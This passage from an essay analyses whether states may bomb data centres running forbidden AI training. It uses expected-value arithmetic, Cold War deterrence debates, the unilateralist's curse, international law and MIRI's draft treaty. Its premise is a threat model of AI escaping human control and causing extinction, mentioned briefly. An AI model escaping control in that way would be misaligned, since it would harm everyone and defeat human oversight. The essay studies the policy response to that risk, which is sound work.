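Someone who thinks any single estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is dishonest can use a range. Suppose the chance is between 1 and 50 percent, and a strike adds 1 to 20 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. If a war would kill 1.4 billion people on average and we count only people alive today, the strike breaks even at an added risk of between 0.3 and 17 points. That range overlaps almost completely with the risk the strike might add. Neither striking nor holding back is better across the full ranges, so neither is clearly better.

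Governments still have to choose, so they need a way to break the tie. One way is to judge each option by the worst figures in the range. If a government holds back, it expects 50 percent of 8 billion deaths, or 4 billion. If it strikes, it expects 47 percent of 8 billion plus 20 percent of 1.4 billion, or 4.04 billion. By this measure, holding back is better because it leads to 1 percent fewer expected deaths.

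If we extend the top of the AI range to Yudkowsky's 95 percent, holding back loses 7.6 billion lives and striking loses 7.4 billion, so the comparison favours striking. The bottom of the range doesn't affect the result, even if a thousand sceptics put the danger at one in a billion. Whoever gets the highest estimate included in the range therefore decides the outcome.

Daniel Ellsberg, who analysed nuclear blackmail for RAND, gave economists their standard example of how people react to unknown odds. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when a red ball wins a prize, and also when a black ball does. No single estimate of the second urn's contents justifies both choices, which people make because they dislike not knowing the odds.

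A person who dislikes unknown odds treats a danger with such odds as worse than its average estimate, so this dislike does not favour the critics. If the researcher reads both ranges pessimistically, his AI figure rises fivefold, from 10 to 50 percent, and his war risk rises fourfold, from 5 points to 20. He still opposes the strike, but by a smaller margin. Giving AI catastrophe less weight because its odds are unknown is the opposite of the attitude most people show when choosing between the urns.

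Ben-Haim, in an article on deterrence for the US Air Force's Air University, suggests a method that needs no probabilities. Planners ask how wrong their estimates could be before an option fails an essential requirement. An option that looks better but is more uncertain can then rank below one that looks worse. A rough version for the strike asks how far six estimates can all be wrong at once, in the direction that weakens the verdict, before the verdict changes. The estimates are the chance of catastrophe, the facility's share, the chance that the attack works, the fraction of danger removed, the loss ratio and the added war risk.

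| Person | Break-even | Added war risk | Verdict | Error in every estimate that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster at 2%, counts the living, expects 5 billion war deaths | 0.19 points | 5 points | Hold back | About 60% |
| Researcher at 10%, counts the living, expects 1.4 billion war deaths | 3.4 points | 5 points | Hold back | About 6% |
| Researcher at 10%, counts future people | 12 points | 5 points | Strike | About 14% |

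The forecaster can be quite wrong about every estimate and still be right to hold back. Both of the researcher's verdicts are much less secure, because nobody knows any of the six numbers to within 14 percent. For bombing to remain justified even if each of his estimates were off by half, his break-even war risk would have to be 48 times the middle estimate, which is more than 100 percent.

Under the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties, governments should not wait for proof before acting against a serious danger. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that in its strong form the principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. It seems to give guidance only because people notice some of those risks and overlook others. Whether people apply it to the strike or to the training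 run will depend on whether they have been reading about Hiroshima or about runaway agents.

Sunstein proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule doesn't help either, because a strike removes only 6 percent of the AI danger, so the worst outcome is human extinction with or without one.

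### Red or dead

Western philosophers had a very similar argument during the Cold War about whether it was right to risk nuclear war to keep the Soviet Union from dominating the world.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell took both sides at different times. Between 1945 and 1948 he suggested more than once that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union had no bomb yet, and he expected it to give in, but he later admitted that he would have been prepared for war if it refused. His suggestion may be the closest precedent for Yudkowsky's proposal, since it called for threatening force to put a dangerous technology under international control.

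Russell changed his policy once both sides had hydrogen bombs. In November 1957 he published an open letter urging Eisenhower and Khrushchev to meet. The New Republic's *Bertrand Russell on Negotiations* (1958) notes that he later proposed ending the production of nuclear weapons, by Britain alone if necessary. If the Soviet Union refused every fair agreement, he would rather live under communism than fight, because he thought that tyrannies eventually end and extinction is permanent.

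Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist, attacked this position in a 1958 article called "A Foreign Policy for Survival" in the *New Leader*, an anti-communist magazine. He and Russell argued there until July, when the magazine printed Russell's "Freedom to Survive" with Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats". Hook thought that people who would accept anything to stay alive have given up what makes life worth living. He also thought that the West was less likely to have to fight if it was ready to.

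In a later essay, Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender. He argued that the balance of terror could last until both sides disarmed under proper controls. He also warned that surrender might not bring safety, and that the West could end up "both Red and Dead".

Neither man's argument depended on probabilities. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan introduced them in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986). He pointed out that each policy only made either Soviet rule or nuclear war more likely and the other less likely, so the choice was not simply between the two outcomes. He argued that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, as long as the increase is not much larger than the decrease and there are no other serious drawbacks. He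 concluded that for the United States, giving up nuclear weapons and relying on conventional defence was better than deterrence as it then stood, but left open whether a third policy, such as a very small arsenal, might be better still.

McMahan saw that the worse one disaster is than another, the larger the increase in the risk of the lesser one we should accept to avoid the worse one. The break-even war risk rests on the same reasoning and has the same weakness. McMahan conceded that if nuclear war was very unlikely under deterrence, disarmament could not reduce the risk by much.

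Douglas Lackey reached a similar conclusion in *Immoral Risks*, using an explicit ratio. He argued that, on utilitarian grounds, deterrence was justified only if it made nuclear war fifteen times less likely than American disarmament would, and he didn't believe it did. The fifteen is a ratio of losses, presumably because a war between two armed powers would be far worse than an attack on a country that could not retaliate. The philosopher James Sterba notes that Lackey endorsed disarmament partly by comparing its expected consequences with those of other strategies.

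The philosopher Gregory Kavka thought such calculations were too unreliable to settle the question, because nobody could say whether the yearly chance of nuclear war was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. People could still judge whether nuclear war was more likely if the West kept its weapons than Soviet domination was if it gave them up, and most thought domination was much more likely. In a 1980 article, Kavka proposed that when probabilities are this unreliable and the two disasters are roughly comparable in severity, the rational choice is the one that minimizes the chance of any disaster. Under that rule, the West could keep its deterrent.

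The rule gives clear answers when applied to striking a data centre. The researcher faces a 10 percent chance of disaster if his government holds back. If it strikes, the chance of an AI catastrophe falls to 9.4 percent, but the chance of one disaster or the other rises to about 14 percent. For him, the rule favours holding back whether the added war risk is 1 point or 20, because even 1 point is more than the 0.6 that the strike removes. For Yudkowsky, the rule favours striking, because a strike raises the chance of escaping both disasters from 5 percent to about 10 percent. With 5 points of added war risk, the rule favours striking once the chance of an AI catastrophe without a strike passes about 47 percent.

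The other Cold War rules give the same results. A strike that removes 0.6 points of AI risk and adds 5 of war risk fails McMahan's test, and one that removes 5.7 passes it. Expected value agrees in both cases if we count only the living. The rules disagree about the researcher who counts future people. With a loss ratio of 20, striking has the higher expected value. McMahan could also accept a larger increase in the lesser risk, because he thought it of the utmost moral importance that future generations exist. Kavka's rule does not apply at that ratio, because the two disasters are no longer of the same order.

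Some of the old argument applies directly to AI, but the role of nuclear war is reversed. Russell saw nuclear war as the permanent disaster and Soviet rule as the one people could recover from. In the argument about AI, extinction by machines is the permanent disaster and nuclear war is the one people would probably recover from, so Russell's reasoning now favours accepting some risk of war. Hook's objection to the false choice still applies, since governments can negotiate, inspect and impose sanctions. His fear of ending up both red and dead also has an equivalent, because a strike could start a war and drive the survivors into a reckless race for AI.

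Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that the spirit of the old slogan "better dead than red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. That attitude would make a country more likely to start a forbidden training run and less likely to yield to threats.

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka (1987) considers a country that can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and achieve nothing that would justify their deaths. It seems right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. He argues that a vengeful government could form this intention but a rational and morally good one could not, because it would know that it had conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out. The alliance in the earlier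 example faces the same problem. Its threat passes the test if it deters 80 percent of the time, but the strike that would follow a failure does not, so its sensible members could recommend the threat but could not sincerely intend to carry it out.

### The most alarmed state

All these rules assume a single decision-maker, but several countries could bomb a data centre, and each would make its own estimate. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any one of several well-meaning parties can act on behalf of all, the action happens if just one of them overestimates its value enough to act. This becomes more likely as the number of parties grows, even if each is unbiased.

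Suppose five states could carry out a strike, and each judges independently whether it is worthwhile. Each has a 10 percent chance of judging it worthwhile if it is a mistake, and a 70 percent chance if it is right.

| Rule | Chance of a strike when it is a mistake | Chance of a strike when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Any state may act alone | 41% | 99.8% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 84% |

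A majority rule prevents nearly all the mistaken strikes, but it also prevents about one justified strike in six. Whether that is a good trade depends on which error is worse, and people who are nearly certain of catastrophe may think the missed strikes are worse.

Bostrom and his co-authors also recommend that a state that is alone in favouring a strike ask why the others decided against it. On these numbers, a government that began with an open mind and whose own analysis favours a strike should be about 88 percent confident that striking is right. If it then learns that the other four considered the same question and chose not to strike, its confidence should drop to 8 percent. Their refusal is weaker evidence if they had separate reasons for it, such as trade with the offending country or a hope that another state would strike.

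In 1981, Israel feared Iraq's reactor more than any other government did. It attacked the reactor alone, without asking the others, and the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Yudkowsky's alliance would be better placed than Israel was if its members had agreed beforehand how many of them must approve an attack.

The curse applies to the training run as well. Rendall and colleagues note that if many developers could build a superintelligence, the least cautious one determines the outcome. Without a binding agreement, the most reckless government could start the run and the most frightened one could bomb it, even if most governments wanted neither. An agreement that required several members to approve a strike would restrain the frightened government, but only if those members judged for themselves. If five members all relied on the same satellite photographs and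 the same American briefing, their votes would be closer to one independent judgment than to five.

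## Who may impose the risk of war on others?

Even if a government calculates that the benefits of a strike outweigh the risks, people in countries that took no part in the decision could object that they never agreed to it. In the Rutgers team's largest scenario, warheads fall on cities in seven countries, which together hold a little over two billion people. If that war killed five billion, nearly three billion of the dead would be in other countries, even if nobody in those seven survived. Whoever starts a dangerous training run also risks the lives of people who never agreed to it.

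### Two claims to protect bystanders

A government that strikes can say that it is defending everyone, including the citizens of the country it attacks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes an October 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and there is "strong public buy-in". A country that trains in breach of a ban has met neither condition. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from human rights law that extinction by AI would be so disproportionate to any legitimate aim that the right to life obliges states to take precautions against it. That gives a state a duty to regulate its own AI companies, which falls far short of a right to bomb another state's. The right to life also protects the people who would starve after a nuclear war.

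Neutral governments can object that a state attacking an unsanctioned AI project is putting them at risk to remove a danger it may have misjudged. The attacker might reply that any deaths would be the fault of whoever launched the nuclear weapons. This has some merit, but a government that considered the risk of retaliation before attacking can't then deny responsibility for it.

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the operation makes that patient more likely to live. By the same reasoning, a strike might be fair to bystanders who did not consent if it lowered each one's overall risk of death. Under the estimate of the researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, a strike removes 0.6 percentage points of AI risk and adds 5 points of war risk. It therefore benefits only people with less than a 12 percent chance of dying in the war, because 12 percent of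 5 is 0.6. If little soot reached the stratosphere, most people outside the warring countries would be below that threshold. If the war caused a severe famine, hardly anyone would be, apart from people in places such as Australia and New Zealand. Under Yudkowsky's estimate, a strike removes 5.7 points of AI risk, so with the same 5 points of war risk it benefits even people certain to die in the war. If the strike instead added 8 points of war risk, the weighted average, it would benefit only people with less than a 71 percent chance of dying in the war.

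By the researcher's figures, the training run adds 3 percentage points of risk for every person on Earth, more than a strike would, so the country running it is the worse offender. But a strike would remove only a fifth of that risk, and the other country's worse behavior doesn't benefit the bystanders a strike endangers.

The test also depends on whose estimates it uses. A neutral government that puts the AI danger at 0.1 percent would think the attack made its people worse off, and it might resent being told that the attack was for their own good.

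### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 requires states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against one another's territory or independence. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal wherever using it would be. An alliance might therefore break the law merely by announcing that it would bomb forbidden data centres.

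In a post introducing their chapter in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen list three exceptions to the ban on using force on another state's territory: that state's consent, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. They think some cyber operations would not count as force, though these might still break the rule against interfering in another country's affairs.

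Article 51 of the Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state needn't wait to be attacked first, and they usually trace the idea to a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

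The question came up again after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. According to UN News' *High-level panel named by Annan proposes far-reaching changes to bolster UN*, a 16-member panel appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan affirmed a right to strike first when an attack is imminent. The American Society of International Law's *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel* quotes the panel as saying that good arguments for preventive action against more distant threats "should be put to the Security Council". The panel feared what would happen if states decided for themselves, and wrote that "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

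Training takes weeks or months, which leaves time for deliberation. Some lawyers would measure imminence by the last good chance to act, and by that standard a training run might count as imminent, because its owners could copy the finished model anywhere. But it still wouldn't be an armed attack, since the country training the model doesn't intend to kill anybody, and if its system killed everyone, its own people would die too. Corn and Jensen concluded that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about competition between the two countries, but the same difficulty applies when the fear is extinction.

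Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises the rules on military force for covering how wars start and how armies fight them but neglecting what states develop in peacetime. He may well be right, but this gap doesn't make an attack lawful, because force is banned unless an exception applies.

International law also lets states plead necessity in emergencies that nobody intended. In 1967 British aircraft bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground off Cornwall, to burn its oil before more of it reached the coast, and no government seems to have objected. But the wreck lay outside any country's territory, and lawyers generally agree that necessity can't excuse a military attack on another state.

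A country that lost a data centre to a strike could also claim the right to defend itself under Article 51 of the UN Charter and ask its allies to help, even if it had been running unsanctioned training. An analysis on the legal site Just Security concluded that Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain, which included the attacks on Amazon's data centres, "undeniably initiated" an armed conflict with both countries.

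### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council can authorise force before any armed attack if it decides that something threatens international peace. In 2004 it described the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as such a threat. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues* reports that Annan's panel urged the Council to consider acting early against "urgent but non-imminent" threats. A forbidden training run could fit that description.

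The UN Security Council can authorise force only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members votes against. The permanent members are the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, and all have nuclear weapons. Members must abstain from some votes on disputes they are party to, but not from votes on using force. In February 2022 eleven members backed a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. The United States or China could likewise veto a resolution authorising force against its own data centre.

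The lawful route is therefore open only against a country that has no veto and no permanent member willing to protect it. The Security Council's best-known call for military force, to defend South Korea in 1950, passed because the Soviet delegate was boycotting the meetings.

A powerful state could ignore the law. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, a commentary on the American war with Iran, accuses the US administration of abandoning any pretence of complying with the law. But the attacker would still need other governments to keep enforcing sanctions, keep sending inspectors and stay out of the fighting, and they are more likely to do so if they think the attack was lawful.

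### The ethics of preventive war

The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 met these conditions. He rejected preventive wars meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. Some state is always growing stronger, so wars would never end if that justified them.

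David Luban argued in his 2004 article "Preventive War" that a moral rule about war has to be open to every state. Rivals such as India and Pakistan each have reason to fear the other's growth. If both may attack early, each also has to fear that the other is about to, which gives it another reason to attack first. Luban made a limited exception for attacks on what he called rogue states, which have a violent ideology, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to do serious harm.

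A rule can be much more dangerous than a single act it permits. If each strike added 5 percentage points to the risk of war, and a general permission led to one strike every five years, the total added risk over twenty years would be about 19 percent. Governments might also extend the permission beyond AI. A state could say that a foreign laboratory working on deadly viruses, or another country's scheme to cool the planet, endangers everyone.

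The fear is that a data centre, whoever owns it, might accidentally kill its owner along with everyone else, which is not quite the kind of threat Walzer had in mind. His objection to wars over the balance of power therefore applies fully to a rival that strikes to stay ahead, but much less to an alliance enforcing a ban that also binds its own members. Even the alliance's strike would fail his condition about intent, because the owner means no harm. Luban's exception doesn't fit well either, since a peaceful democracy could run the most dangerous data centre in the world. It also requires the harm to be highly probable, which Yudkowsky would claim but the researcher could not.

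The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane gave a more permissive answer in a 2004 article in *Ethics & International Affairs*. They would allow preventive force against those who wrongly impose a grave risk on others, which describes a forbidden training run fairly well. The state would first have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review afterwards. It would be penalized if the review went against it, and states that obstructed a justified action would also bear some of the cost. If the Council failed to act, a coalition of democracies could decide instead. The Stanley Center similarly suggests that a state that strikes first should have to prove the threat was real, and might eventually be held accountable if it wasn't.

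A strike on a data centre would be harder to review than the invasion of Iraq, after which inspectors could look for the weapons and report that there were no stockpiles. Reviewers could find out how much computation the training run had used and whether the attacker had described its evidence honestly, but they could never learn whether the finished model would have escaped control. If the strike had started a nuclear war, there might be nobody able to impose a penalty. A coalition of democracies would also exclude China, without which a ban on large training runs would hardly work.

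### What MIRI's draft agreement allows

Article XII of the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 lets any member take "Protective Actions", which may include military attacks on AI hardware. The member must have "credible evidence" that a state, whether or not it has joined, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

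The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. This promise is worth including because it might keep an attack from drawing in allies, but the country under attack may have made the same promise, and nobody should expect that country to keep it.

An Executive Council reviews each action only afterwards. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by unanimous consensus. If that rule covers these reviews, the Council could condemn an American strike only with America's agreement. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme is stricter because a state must make its case to others before it attacks.

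*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a different council, with fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Most decisions need only a majority, so none of the five could block a finding against itself. This seems fairer, but great powers are less likely to accept it. Its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law".

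Both drafts forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. The draft on the book's website also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Read literally, these terms would let a member attack a run about a quarter the size of one that has already proved harmless. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows where the danger begins. The requirement of proportionality ought to rule out bombing over a small breach, but under Article XII the attacker is the first to judge what is proportionate.

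Signing the draft treaty would help make a strike lawful, but only against states that had signed it. A state can agree in advance to intervention on its territory. African Union members have done so for genocide and other mass crimes, provided the Union's assembly decides to intervene. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts if the government objects when the troops arrive. Under the draft, a government that wants to withdraw must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its AI chips, and it could still be attacked after it leaves.

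A treaty can't take away the rights of a state that never signed it, and the UN Charter overrides other agreements. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence. They say self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten every state. This argument goes well beyond what Annan's panel accepted.

| Strike | Did the target accept the rule? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
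| Authorised by the Security Council | Yes, by joining the UN | Clear |
| By treaty members on another member | Yes, by signing | Disputed |
| By treaty members on a state that stayed out | No | None without the Security Council |
| By a single rival, with no treaty | No | None without the Security Council |

The law treats the last two rows alike, but bystanders have reason to see them differently. If the treaty's members had 85 percent of the world's population, most of the people at risk would live under governments that had agreed to the rule and to the danger of enforcing it. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so a strike by the United States alone would endanger the other 96 percent without their governments' agreement. A government's signature is a rough substitute for its people's consent, and a poor one in a dictatorship, but a public debate over ratification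 would at least put the question to some of those people. The preamble of another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, affirms that AI poses risks "at least as severe as" those of nuclear war. A parliament that ratified it would have openly accepted something close to the ranking in Yudkowsky's essay.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt and high where rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage. These ratings are the authors' judgements, and the low one applies to a halt that works, when no country needs to bomb another to enforce it.

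### Nuclear-armed states that stay out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, is one of the most widely accepted treaties in the world. Apart from South Sudan, the only countries outside it are India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which withdrew, and all four have nuclear weapons. Countries that stay out of a ban on AI training may likewise be the ones most willing and able to resist it.

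Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for Article XII, including the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, when neither country had nuclear weapons. They also mention North Korea, which did get them, and concede that the sanctions that followed didn't stop its programme. If anything, these cases suggest that governments bomb countries without nuclear weapons and impose sanctions on those that have them.

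In a post on the forum LessWrong about countries that don't join the agreement, MIRI argues that partial membership would be enough if members controlled the supply of advanced chips. Members would attract others by offering access to supervised computing, and would deny chips to those who refused. A state that persisted would face sanctions, then cyber operations, then the seizure or disabling of its hardware. The post makes no separate provision for a holdout with nuclear weapons, though it says countries with very large numbers of advanced chips must be members. Cutting off chips might well work against North Korea or Pakistan without military force. MIRI also admits that if members doubted they could stop a holdout, they might give up on the agreement and start racing to develop AI themselves.

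MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a coalition against superintelligence to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the Soviet Union and the Western powers against Hitler. It says that some powerful actors can't be deterred from building superintelligence, so societies that want to survive must make it impossible for them. But the Allies were fighting a country that had attacked them, and the essay concedes that superintelligence isn't an external enemy of that kind. A LessWrong commenter on the essay thought it would be "very risky" for the United States and China to fight each other to prevent AGI, and much less risky to keep it from countries further behind.

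Other specialists doubt that the treaty is the right model. Contributors to the Perry World House and RAND collection broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, and one idea in the collection is a cartel that would separate military from civilian uses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is more hopeful. In its game-theory model, as in that of Abraham and colleagues, restraint can serve both superpowers' interests if they come to see losing control of AI as bad enough.

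MIRI's draft depends on that happening in both Washington and Beijing. If either refused to join, the Executive Council would have only one of its two founding members. If that member then struck the other country's data centres, it would be a single rival attacking a country that had never accepted the rule.
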